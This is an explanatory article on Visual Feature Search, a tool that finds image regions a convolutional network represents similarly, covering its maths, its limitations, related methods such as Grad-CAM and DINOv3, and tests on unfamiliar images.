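# Explaining convolutional networks by searching for images with similar internal features

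## What a convolutional network computes, and three ways to explain it

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that analyses an image by passing it through a long series of filters. Its most common use is classification, in which it gives a score to each category on a fixed list and labels the image with the highest-scoring one. Programmers choose how to arrange the filters, but training on labelled photographs sets the millions of numbers inside them, which are hard to interpret directly. Several families of methods try to explain what a trained network responds to. In one of them, region search, a user highlights part of an image and a program searches a dataset for the regions that the network represents most similarly. *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich and Fong, 2022) introduced an open-source tool for this, called Visual Feature Search.

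### From a photograph to a class score

A photograph of a car on snow, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, gives a convolutional network 150,528 numbers as input, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network in this example is ResNet-50, the 50-layer version of a design that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Those photographs were the part of the much larger ImageNet collection that a yearly competition used.

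The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, here 7 by 7 positions with three colours each, or 147 weights. The program lays the block over one patch of the photograph, multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The program then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the whole photograph, which gives a 112 by 112 grid of sums. Because the weights stay the same everywhere, a filter for upright edges can detect both the side of the car door and a fence post in the background. A function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative sum with zero.

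A layer with 64 filters produces 64 numbers at each position in the grid. Its whole output for one image is called a feature map, and each position in the grid is called a cell. A channel consists of the numbers that one filter produces, one at each cell.

Later filters take the previous layer's feature map as input instead of pixels, so they respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced strong responses in a much shallower network back to the pixels that caused them. The second layer responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses.

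As the patterns grow more complex, the grid shrinks. Some of the shrinking comes from pooling, which replaces a neighbourhood of cells with a single summary number per channel (max pooling keeps the largest). The rest comes from filters that move two cells at a time. ResNet-50 does this in five stages, which researchers refer to by the names in the table:

| Stage | Grid of cells | Channels per cell |
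|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| conv2 | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| conv3 | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| conv4 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| conv5 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |

The stages from conv2 onwards consist of blocks of three convolutions, and each block adds its input to the result of its convolutions. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced these shortcuts because very deep networks were hard to train without them.

At the end of conv5, the network has turned the photograph of the car into a 7 by 7 grid, with 2,048 numbers in each cell. Neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart on the photograph. One cell may lie over the windscreen and another over the snow in front of the bumper, though pixels well beyond those spots also affect the numbers in each cell.

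Two steps remain. Average pooling takes the mean of each channel over the 49 cells, which leaves a single list of 2,048 numbers and discards their positions. A final layer then multiplies this list by a set of weights for each category. Write $A_{ij}^k$ for the value of channel $k$ at the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to category $c$, and $Z$ for the number of cells. Leaving aside a constant for each category, the score is

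$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}^k .$$

A final function, the softmax, converts the thousand scores into probabilities that sum to one. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the correct label, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

The sums in the formula can change places. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, write out the rearranged version:

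$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the score for one cell, so the network's score for "snowplow" is the average of 49 local scores, one for the windscreen cell, one for the bumper cell, and so on.

### Why nearness means something

A list of numbers is called a vector. A vector of two numbers gives a point on a sheet of paper, and a vector of 2,048 numbers gives a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, where distances and angles follow the same rules. The space containing a network's vectors is called an embedding space, or activation space in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). Every cell of every image has a point in this space, and so does every whole image once average pooling has reduced it to one vector.

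Points close together aren't guaranteed to represent similar things, but training encourages it. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so two images with nearly identical pooled vectors must get nearly the same score in all thousand categories. Training pushes images with the same label toward similar scores, and one way to achieve this is to bring their vectors closer together. But two vectors that are far apart can also produce identical scores if they differ only along directions that don't affect the final layer's output.

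In practice, the vectors of each category do gather around their average. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, observed this in three network designs on seven datasets when they kept training after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. By the end, the networks' decisions came close to simply choosing the category whose average vector was nearest.

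That finding concerns the pooled vectors of training images, whereas region search compares cells, usually from images the network was not trained on. The support for comparing cells is weaker and comes from the rearranged formula. Two conv5 cells with nearly the same vector add nearly the same amount to each of the thousand scores, so in that sense the network treats them as alike. This holds strictly only for the last feature map. To save memory in their ResNet-50 experiments, Ulrich and Fong take the features one convolution before the end of a block, which gives a 7 by 7 grid with 512 channels. They still call these features conv5, although one more convolution and the addition of a shortcut come between them and the scores.

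How close two regions are in feature space also depends on what helps the network predict the training labels. If most snowplows in the training photographs stand on snow, the snow helps predict the label, and the network may learn features that encode it. Two regions may then be close because they show the same kind of object, or because they show different objects that are often photographed in the same kind of place.

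### Where, what, and what else

Suppose ResNet-50 labels the car on snow "snowplow". This is a realistic mistake. In the later workshop version of their paper, Ulrich and Fong discuss earlier work in which VGG16, another convolutional network, consistently mistook vehicles on snow for snowmobiles or snowplows. A user who wants to understand the error can ask at least three questions.

One question is where in the photograph the evidence for "snowplow" lies. A saliency map shows this as a heatmap over the image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed one from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. Zeiler and Fergus addressed the same question more directly by sliding a grey square across the image and recording how far the probability of the correct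 label fell at each position.

Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, works on a feature map instead of on pixels. It has two steps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for category $c$ before the softmax. The first formula measures how strongly the score would rise if a channel's values rose, and averages this over all cells to get one weight per channel. The second multiplies every channel by its weight, adds the channels up cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero. Suppose only two channels matter at some cell, one with value 2 and weight 0.5, the other with value 4 and weight −0.3. The total is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the map is zero there. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative totals because such places probably belong to other categories,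 and they found that maps without this step sometimes highlighted more than the intended category.

In ResNet-50 the channels of conv5 go straight into average pooling and then the final layer, so the weight $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c$ up to a constant factor. The Grad-CAM map therefore consists of the 49 local scores from the rearranged formula, with the negative ones set to zero. The heatmaps look blurry because they stretch 49 numbers over 50,176 pixels.

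For the car, the heatmap for "snowplow" might be bright along the bottom of the picture and dark over the bodywork. This would mean that the network based the label on the ground and hardly at all on the vehicle. But the heatmap shows only a location, and snow is white, smooth, cold-coloured and free of lane markings, so the user couldn't tell which of these properties mattered.

Feature visualisation starts from the other end, with a part of the network, and asks what that part responds to. The answer is a synthetic image. Simonyan and colleagues look for the image $I$ that solves

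$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term is the score for category $c$. The second is a regulariser, a penalty that grows with the squared size of the pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The procedure resembles training, except that the program holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels step by step. Simonyan and colleagues maximise the raw score rather than the probability, because a program can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of the other categories.

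The same method works for a single channel or cell if its value replaces $S_c$. Without some constraint, the result is mostly noise. Olah and colleagues describe images full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the network strongly and never occur in real life. Their remedies include penalising fine detail, requiring the image to still excite the network when the program shifts or rotates it slightly, and steering the search with a second model that has learned what photographs look like. Each constraint makes the picture more natural but makes it harder to know whether a given detail came from the network under study or the constraint.

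An image synthesised for "snowplow" might show fragments of a blade against patches of white, which would suggest that white ground alone raises the score. This tells the user something about the category, but the image has no connection to the photograph, so the user cannot tell whether the white patches contributed to this particular mistake. The user could instead visualise a channel that was strongly active over the snow, but a single channel or cell may not represent a single concept. Olah and colleagues show one unit that responds to the faces of two kinds of animal and to car bodies.

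Region search uses all the channels at once. Ulrich and Fong use it to ask, "what does the model consider to be most similar to this image region?" The user highlights the snow in front of the bumper, and the program returns regions of other photographs with the closest features. If these show ski slopes, frozen lakes and snowmobile tracks, the network represents this ground as winter scenery. The ground is less likely to be the cause if the results show wet asphalt with cars on it, because the network has then grouped the snow with roads. A heatmap or a synthetic "snowplow" image would not distinguish these two cases.

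The search doesn't use the network's score for "snowplow", so even a page full of ski slopes doesn't prove that the resemblance caused the error. The user also has to guess what the results have in common, which can go wrong. Zeiler and Fergus collected the patches of real images that most strongly activated one channel in the fifth layer of their network, and the patches seemed to have little in common. The channel turned out to respond to the grass in the background, not to the objects in front of it.

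Ulrich and Fong place region search closest to feature visualisation because both examine a network's internal representation, while saliency maps explain its output from outside. Region search shares one strength with saliency maps in that it starts from a particular photograph. The two also work well together, since a heatmap can suggest which region to highlight and the search can then show what the network groups with that region.

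### The same machinery as image retrieval

Region search is similar to uploading a picture to a search engine to find others like it, which computer scientists call content-based image retrieval. The program computes features for the query and for every image in a database, then returns the images whose features are closest to the query's. Many retrieval systems take those features from convolutional networks, and Ulrich and Fong name such systems as an inspiration for their tool.

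Engineers and researchers treat a bad search result differently. If the search on a car dealer's website returns a snowmobile for the photograph of the car on snow, an engineer will consider it a failure and retrain or replace the network. A researcher studying the network will treat the snowmobile as a finding about it. The researcher also has to leave the features unchanged, because tuning them to get more pleasing results would produce evidence about a different network.

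Researchers were using neighbours in this second way well before anyone built a tool for it. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) showed five test images, each beside the training images whose vectors in the last hidden layer were closest to its own. These comparisons used whole images, and readers could not change them. Ulrich and Fong let the user choose the region to compare, and they considered it just as important that the user could change the region and search again within seconds.

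## How the region search works, step by step

A program needs only one vector per image to compare two whole photographs. Searching for a highlighted region takes more work because the best match could be anywhere in any image in the dataset, and the program has to check every location while the user waits. Visual Feature Search (VFS) searches 50,000 images in about a quarter of a second, using a few simple operations on feature maps. Researchers had already tried some of these operations in other tools.

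### From whole images to parts of images

Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, compared whole images and then worked out how much each part of a picture contributed to the result. Their networks had learned to give similar vectors to photographs of the same landmark, person or hotel. They compared vectors using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

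Suppose the network ends in average pooling. Write $\mathbf{a}_p$ for the vector at cell $p$ of one image's last feature map, $\mathbf{b}_p$ for the vector at cell $p$ of the other image's, and $N$ for the number of cells. Pooling gives the averages $\bar{\mathbf{a}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \mathbf{a}_p$ and $\bar{\mathbf{b}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \mathbf{b}_p$. The similarity of the two images is then

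$$s = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{a}}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{b}}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{a}}\rVert\,\lVert\bar{\mathbf{b}}\rVert} = \sum_p \frac{\mathbf{a}_p\cdot\bar{\mathbf{b}}}{N\,\lVert\bar{\mathbf{a}}\rVert\,\lVert\bar{\mathbf{b}}\rVert}.$$

The right-hand side only writes out the average $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ as a sum, so each term belongs to one cell and the terms add up exactly to the score. The program can therefore draw the terms as a heatmap over the first image. The same rearrangement split the "snowplow" score into 49 local scores earlier, but with the category's weights instead of the other image's average vector.

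For example, suppose each image has two cells and two channels. The first image has the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the second has the same vectors in the opposite order. Both averages are (1.5, 2), with length 2.5, so the similarity is 1. In the first image, the first cell contributes 4.5 / 12.5 = 0.36 of the similarity and the second contributes 8 / 12.5 = 0.64.

For networks that end in max pooling, Stylianou and colleagues credit each channel's value to the cell that supplied the maximum, and divide it evenly if several cells tie. They included every channel because earlier visualisations had shown only the ten that contributed most to a match. In a face-recognition network, those ten made up less than 30 percent of the score on average across 1,000 pairs of images from the same class.

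The contributions shown in the heatmap can also be used to search by region. The user marks an area of the query image, the program adds up the contributions of the cells inside it, and it sorts the database by this sum instead of by the full score. Stylianou and colleagues used this method to look for landmarks with similar archways and hotels with similar bedspreads.

However, the sum doesn't reveal where in the other picture the matching archway is. Writing out $\bar{\mathbf{b}}$ as well makes the reason visible:

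$$s = \frac{1}{N^2\,\lVert\bar{\mathbf{a}}\rVert\,\lVert\bar{\mathbf{b}}\rVert}\sum_p\sum_q \mathbf{a}_p\cdot\mathbf{b}_q .$$

The score contains a term for every pair of cells, and the heatmap's value at a cell $p$ is the sum of the terms for all pairs that include $p$. An archway in the query can therefore get the same value from one strong match as from many faint ones scattered over the other image. Pless's research group acknowledged this in a later post, *What corresponding parts make two images similar?*, describing the earlier maps as having "no notion" of which parts corresponded.

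Comparing individual cells avoids the problem. From about 2020, browser-based tools did this live. The user pointed at one spot in an image, and the program coloured every other spot by how similar its vector was. *Interactive Similarity Overlays* (Fong, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2021) let readers hover over an animal's nose, for example, and see which other patches a network represented similarly. The patches had a fixed size, and the display covered a single image or a small set of about ten.

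Ruth Fong then developed VFS with Devon Ulrich. They trace the idea to discussions with computer scientist David Bau and to his prototype of a similar visualisation. Their highlighting tool builds on GANPaint, another program by Bau and colleagues, in which a user marks an area of a picture for an image-generating network to edit. Compared with the 2021 overlays, VFS lets the user draw a region of any shape and searches a whole dataset for it.

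### From a highlighted region to a ranked list

The user first chooses a trained network, one of its layers and a search dataset. The program runs every dataset image through the network as far as that layer and stores the feature maps. It needs to do this only once for each combination of network, layer and dataset.

The user then opens a query image and highlights a region with the mouse. The drawing is a mask with one value per pixel, which the program shrinks to match the feature map, because the map has far fewer cells. With the conv5 features of ResNet-50, a drawing on a 224 by 224 photograph becomes a 7 by 7 mask, where each entry covers a square 32 pixels wide. In the workshop version of the paper, Ulrich and Fong allow mask values between 0 and 1, so a cell at the edge of the drawing can count partially.

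Next, the program multiplies the vector at each cell of the query's feature map by the mask value there. Cells outside the drawing become zero, and the program crops away rows and columns that contain only zeros. It then joins the remaining vectors end to end into a single list, called the query vector. For a drawing that covers three rows and two columns, the query vector has 3 × 2 × 512 = 3,072 numbers.

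The program finds candidates by placing the same mask at every position where it fits on each dataset image's feature map. On a seven-by-seven map, a mask three cells high and two cells wide fits in five vertical and six horizontal positions, which makes 30 candidates per image and 1.5 million in a dataset of 50,000 images. The program masks and flattens each candidate in the same way as the query, computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, and shows the user the regions with the highest scores.

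The two-cell example above shows what produces a high similarity in this comparison. The user highlights both cells of an image, whose vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 4), so the query vector is (3, 0, 0, 4), with length 5. The last column of the table gives the similarity if the two cells were averaged first.

| Candidate cells | Dot product with query | Length | Score | Score after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
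| (6, 0), (0, 8) | 50 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 0), (0, 0) | 9 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 4), (3, 0) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Every number in the top candidate is twice the query's, but cosine similarity ignores overall size, so the match is perfect. The middle candidate matches the query in one cell and is blank in the other. The bottom candidate contains the query's vectors in swapped positions. Averaging makes it identical to the query, but VFS scores it zero because it compares each query cell only with the candidate cell in the same position.

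The example also shows that highlighted cells don't count equally. A candidate with (0, 0) and (0, 4) would score 0.8, not 0.6, because the second cell of the query has the longer vector. If a user highlights a car door and some snow, and the network responds much more strongly to the door, the ranking will mostly reflect the door. Searching for each part separately would show whether this has happened.

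### Using the region as a filter

Building and comparing 1.5 million lists one by one would be slow, so Ulrich and Fong use a convolution instead. The network's own layers use the same operation, and graphics processors (GPUs) run it quickly in parallel.

Let $m_p$ be the mask value at cell $p$ of the query, and let $\delta$ be a shift by some number of rows and columns. The candidate at shift $\delta$ pairs the query's cell $p$ with the dataset image's cell $p+\delta$. The query vector contains the numbers $m_p\mathbf{a}_p$, and the candidate contains $m_p\mathbf{b}_{p+\delta}$. Their cosine similarity is therefore

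$$\mathrm{score}(\delta) = \frac{\sum_p m_p^2\,\mathbf{a}_p\cdot\mathbf{b}_{p+\delta}}{\sqrt{\sum_p m_p^2\lVert\mathbf{a}_p\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_p m_p^2\lVert\mathbf{b}_{p+\delta}\rVert^2}} .$$

The numerator is a convolution with weights $m_p^2\mathbf{a}_p$. The program uses the highlighted region as a filter and applies it to every stored feature map. One pass gives the dot products for all 30 positions in an image.

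The mask is squared because it applies to both the query and the candidate. The convolution uses the dataset's feature maps unmasked, so the program includes both factors in the filter by multiplying the query's features by the mask twice. The second multiplication only changes the result for partly covered cells, where the mask is between 0 and 1. Suppose the mask values in the two-cell example are 1 and 0.5. The masked query is then (3, 0, 0, 2), and its squared length is 13. If the program compared the region with itself but applied the mask only once, the numerator would be 9 + 0.5 × 16 = 17 and the score would be 17/13, or about 1.3, which is impossible because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. With the second factor, the numerator is 9 + 0.25 × 16 = 13 and the score is 1.

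The first square root in the denominator is the length of the query vector, which the program computes once per search. The second is the length of the candidate, which varies by position. Ulrich and Fong compute the candidate lengths with "a similar convolution", whose steps follow from the formula. The program squares every number in the dataset's feature map, adds up the squares over the channels at each cell, slides the squared mask over the resulting grid, and takes the square root. In the two-cell example, the candidate (6, 0), (0, 8) has squared sums of 36 and 64. With a mask of ones, these add up to 100, so the length is 10, as shown in the table.

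The shortcut is exact. VFS scores every position in every image, so it can't miss a good match by skipping it. Some search engines risk this because they accept approximate neighbours to speed up large searches.

### Time and memory

Computing the feature maps is the slow part. For 50,000 images, ResNet-50 took about 20 minutes on Google Colab, a service that runs notebooks of code on rented machines. Ulrich and Fong therefore save the features in a compressed archive that other people can download. Loading the archive took 31 seconds on average. A demonstration notebook that doesn't use stored features limits the search to 1,000 images.

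In the later version of the paper, Ulrich and Fong timed searches for 20 hand-drawn regions on a GPU with 16 GB of memory. Each image's features were a 7 by 7 by 512 array of 32-bit numbers.

| Images | Size of stored features | Search from GPU memory | Search from ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.34 GB | 0.139 s | 0.820 s |
| 50,000 | 4.67 GB | 0.263 s | 1.668 s |
| 75,000 | 7.01 GB | 0.420 s | 2.542 s |
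| 100,000 | 9.35 GB | 0.564 s | 3.435 s |

Search time grows roughly in proportion to the number of images. A search is about six times slower when the features are stored in the computer's ordinary memory (RAM), mainly because the computer has to copy them to the GPU in batches for every search. Ulrich and Fong expect the tool to be most useful for collections of around 100,000 images. That is enough for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, but far short of the 1.28 million images that ResNet-50 trained on. At the same rate, storing their features would take about 120 GB. In practice, users therefore usually search held-out images and may never see the training photographs that shaped a feature.

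Ulrich and Fong chose the 512-channel features inside the last block over its 2,048-channel output partly to save memory. The output would need four times the space, nearly 19 GB for 50,000 images, and would no longer fit on the GPU in their test. However, the 512 channels describe only what this block is about to contribute, so the comparison leaves out whatever the network carries past the block through the shortcut.

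### What the design rules out

VFS moves the mask up, down and sideways, but doesn't turn, mirror or resize it. Suppose a user highlights a car that faces left, with the headlight in one cell and the door in the next. In a picture of the same car facing right, the headlight and door have swapped places, as in the bottom row of the first table. With real features the score wouldn't fall to zero, because neighbouring cells have a lot in common, but it could fall far enough to drop the picture from the top results. A car photographed from half the distance could also score low, because it covers about twice as many cells in each direction and the mask fits over only a quarter of it.

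So if a search finds no right-facing cars, the network may represent them with different features, or it may use the same features for headlights and doors in a different layout. Searching with a single cell can help distinguish these cases, since one cell has no layout. The user can also mirror the query image and search again. Averaging the highlighted cells would have made the tool less sensitive to layout, but it would also have made regions with the same contents in a different order indistinguishable.

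The choice of layer also changes the results. With a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs, Ulrich and Fong searched for matches to a bird and a dog at two depths, conv4 and the deeper conv5. The conv4 neighbours included several species of bird and several breeds of dog, often in a similar pose to the query. The conv5 neighbours were all eagles for the bird and all one breed for the dog, and they generally varied more in orientation and setting. This is consistent with conv5's position directly before the class scores, where training most strongly favours similar features for images that share a label. Each search therefore shows only which images are similar at one layer, and a user who looks only at conv5 could wrongly conclude that the network does not encode pose.

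Deeper layers also have coarser grids. A conv4 cell corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide, and a conv5 cell corresponds to one 32 pixels wide. In conv5, a face 20 pixels across is smaller than the smallest region a user can select, and the program can mark its results only in whole cells. For this reason, Ulrich and Fong had to sort faces by size when they tested how well the results fitted them.

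### When the match lies outside the highlight

The squares of 16 and 32 pixels describe the spacing of the cells, but each cell draws on a much larger part of the image, called its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derive formulas for its size in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. A filter $k$ cells wide extends the field by $k-1$ times the distance in pixels between the cells it reads. Three successive layers of 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time therefore have fields 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide.

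In ResNet-50 the distance between cells keeps doubling, so the receptive field grows quickly. It is 7 pixels wide after the first layer and 11 after the max pooling that follows. The three blocks of conv2 add 8 pixels each, bringing it to 35. The four blocks of conv3 then add 16 each, the six of conv4 add 32 each, and the three of conv5 add 64 each, bringing it to 483. Araujo and colleagues list the same figure in the software library that accompanies their article. The last convolution of conv5, which expands 512 channels to 2,048, uses 1 by 1 filters that don't widen the field, so the figure also holds for the features in VFS. The photograph is only 224 pixels wide, so in principle practically every pixel can influence every cell, even those in the corners.

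In practice, most of the influence comes from pixels near the centre of the receptive field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that in many cases the pixels' influence follows a bell curve that falls off quickly from the centre, so the effective field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. Counting paths helps to show why. With three layers of filters, each three positions wide, along a single row of pixels, seven pixels can affect the final cell. The middle pixel is connected to it by seven paths, the pixels on either side by six each, the next pair by three each, and the outermost pair by one each. If all the weights are about equal, the middle pixel has about seven times the influence of the outermost ones. The contrast grows with more layers.

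Researchers can also measure the effective field. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes a method that takes the derivative of a cell's value with respect to each pixel, discards the negative values, and adds up the rest over many images. The result looks like a soft round spot instead of the square theoretical field.

But even if the effective field were only a tenth as wide as the theoretical 483 pixels, it would be 48 pixels wide, or 1.5 times as wide as the square that the user sees. The bell curve is also an average over many images, and a distant object with strong contrast might matter more than usual in any one photograph.

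Training does little to keep information about an object in the cell over that object. If the evidence for "dog" moved from the cell over the dog to the cell next to it, the average over all cells would stay the same, and so would every class score. Only the layout of the filters links a cell to its part of the image, and by conv5 that link is weak.

A highlighted match can therefore rest on something outside the highlight. Suppose a user selects the windscreen of the car on snow and VFS returns windscreens of other cars, all in winter scenes. The network may treat windscreens as alike, or the windscreen cells may contain traces of the snow around them. Ulrich and Fong found a possible case of this when they searched for a face using a network trained on pictures without people. Several of the highlighted regions contained no face, but two of those images had a face elsewhere. The highlighted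 cells may have picked up the nearby face, although two images could be a coincidence.

To test for this, the user can adapt Zeiler and Fergus's grey square to cover everything outside the highlighted region, then recompute the features and repeat the search. If the results stay about the same, the surroundings probably weren't responsible. If they change completely, the surroundings may have mattered, but the large grey area may also have affected the results, because it is unlike anything in the training photographs. Blurring the surroundings, or replacing them with those of another picture, can help separate the two explanations.

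### Vision transformers and newer features

Many recent image models are vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Its layers then mix information between tokens through attention, which computes from the tokens themselves how much each one should draw on every other. Each token still corresponds to its original patch, so a program can arrange the tokens in the same grid as the patches and run the same search. Ulrich and Fong state that VFS works with vision transformers because it needs only a grid of vectors, but all the searches they report use convolutional networks.

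Attention makes the receptive field even less informative. Any patch can influence any other in a single layer at any distance, so the design doesn't make influence fall off in a bell curve. How local a cell remains depends on what the network learned in training.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how this can go wrong. DINOv3 is a family of vision networks from Meta that learn without labels. The largest has 6.7 billion parameters, uses patches 16 pixels wide and produces 4,096 numbers for each patch. During training, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Part of the training compares whole crops of an image. Another part, called iBOT, hides some patches from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's output for them.

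To check the quality of the patch vectors, Siméoni and colleagues mark one patch and colour all the others by their cosine similarity to it, much as the 2021 overlays did. After 200,000 training steps, the maps were smooth and the similar patches lay where expected. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had become similar to the marked one. The network kept getting better at classifying whole images, but its accuracy at labelling individual areas began to fall after about 200,000 steps. Over the same period, the patch vectors grew more similar to the vector that summarises the whole image. A region search would therefore have returned worse matches with the later network, even though that network scored higher on classification, the usual test.

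Their remedy is called Gram anchoring. Let $X_S$ be a matrix with one row for each patch of an image, which holds the student's vector for that patch scaled to length 1. The product $X_S X_S^\top$ then contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. $X_G$ is the same matrix from an earlier version of the network, whose similarity maps were still clean. The training adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Gram}} = \big\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \big\rVert_F^2 ,$$

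which is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables of similarities. The individual vectors may change as long as the similarities between them stay close to those of the earlier network. Siméoni and colleagues switched the penalty on only after a million steps, and it still repaired badly degraded features. Results on tasks that depend on individual patches improved within the first 10,000 steps. Anchoring to the network from step 100,000 or 200,000 made little difference, but anchoring to the one from step one million gave worse results.

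With these features a user could select much smaller regions than with ResNet-50. Siméoni and colleagues show similarity maps for images of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, which have 65,536 patches. Public demonstrations let anyone try this with their own pictures. *DINOv3: patch similarity visualizer* marks the patches most similar to the one the user clicks, and *DINOv3 Patch Similarity (Self & Cross)* can also mark the best match in another image. Both compare one patch at a time within one or two images. Searching a dataset would take a lot of storage. Even at 224 by 224 pixels, the largest DINOv3 network produces a 14 by 14 grid of vectors, each with 4,096 numbers. That is 32 times as much data as the ResNet-50 features in VFS, or about 150 GB for 50,000 images. Smaller DINOv3 networks would need less.

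Clean similarity maps don't guarantee the good matches between images that region search needs, because the Gram penalty applies to pairs of patches within the same image. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to region search. They cut out a piece covering a tenth of an image, enlarged it to full size, and ran both the enlarged piece and the full image through the network. For each patch of the enlarged piece, they used cosine similarity to find the most similar patch in the full image. They counted a match as correct if it lay inside the area the piece came from. Random guessing would be correct about 10 percent of the time.

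Weng and colleagues trained their own networks on ImageNet, in four sizes, with and without the iBOT part. In the second smallest, iBOT lowered the share of correct matches by about 17 percentage points, to 24.8 percent. Standard Gram anchoring raised it to 30.1 percent, and anchoring to a network trained without iBOT raised it to 40.8 percent, nearly the level of the network that never used iBOT. In the two largest networks, iBOT raised the share by three to four points. The test is harder than a typical VFS search because the enlarged piece shows everything at about three times its original size, but easier because the correct match is always present in the image.

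Vectors can also produce correct matches without preserving what a region looked like. Weng and colleagues tried to recover each patch's colours, edges and texture from its vector with a simple linear formula. In the final layer of the two largest networks, iBOT made all of these harder to recover, even though the same networks had become better at matching. For the second largest, anchoring to a network without iBOT restored some of the lost detail but made the matches worse. These networks are much smaller than the largest DINOv3 model, so the numbers may not carry over, but the results are a reason for caution when searching with models like it. If a user highlights a patch of knitted wool and the results all show knitted wool, the vectors may match because they encode the stitches, or because they encode that the patch is part of a jumper, with little information about its texture.

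## Testing a network on unfamiliar pictures

A network that labels ordinary photographs well can still fail on drawings, odd photographs or pictures from a new camera. Its accuracy on such pictures shows how often it fails, but not what it confuses them with. To study this, Ulrich and Fong used VFS on out-of-domain images, which differ in source or style from the network's training images. They highlighted part of an unfamiliar picture and checked whether its nearest neighbours still showed the same kind of thing.

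### Mosques, wheels and peppers

One experiment used ResNet-50's conv5 features to search ImageNet's validation photographs. The queries showed mosques, unicycles and bell peppers. Each subject appeared in an ordinary ImageNet test photograph, a photograph from the deliberately difficult ImageNet-A collection, and a drawing from the ImageNet-Sketch collection.

| Highlighted | ImageNet photograph | ImageNet-A photograph | Drawing |
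|---|---|---|---|
| Mosque | similar buildings | similar textures, not mosques | similar textures, not mosques |
| Unicycle wheel | unicycle wheels, above 0.9 | unrelated things, below 0.8 | unicycle wheels, below 0.8 |
| Bell pepper | bell peppers, above 0.9 | no peppers, below 0.8 | no peppers, below 0.8 |

The ordinary photograph of a mosque also scored much higher than the other two mosque pictures. The drawing of a unicycle was the only unfamiliar query that retrieved images of the same kind of object, in this case photographs of unicycle wheels.

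The failures on ImageNet-A are less informative than they look, because its photographs were chosen for ResNet-50's failure to recognise them. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) took photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and kept only those that ResNet-50 labelled incorrectly and for which it gave the correct category no more than 15 percent confidence, which left 7,500. If most conv5 cells over the mosque had resembled those of other mosques, the score for "mosque" would probably have been high and the photograph would not be in the collection. A search with ResNet-50 was therefore unlikely to find other mosques. The neighbours do show what the features resembled instead, in this case other pictures with similar textures.

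A fairer comparison would use ordinary ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 also mislabels while giving the right label low confidence. If their neighbours are just as unrelated, the unusual source of the ImageNet-A pictures isn't the cause of the poor matches.

Ulrich and Fong attribute the mosque failures to unusual scale and texture. But scale can also spoil the search itself, since VFS never resizes the mask. Searching with a single cell from the dome would help rule this out.

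### Animals at other cameras

The other experiment used iWildCam, a dataset of photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The network was a ResNet-50 that had learned to detect animals and identify their species. For each query, Ulrich and Fong looked at the three best matches overall and the three best with at most one from each camera location.

When Ulrich and Fong highlighted an animal, the search found similar regions in images from other locations, with scores of about 0.9. For a deer at night, the top three results were other deer, all from different locations. When they highlighted a patch of background instead, only images from the same location scored above 0.7.

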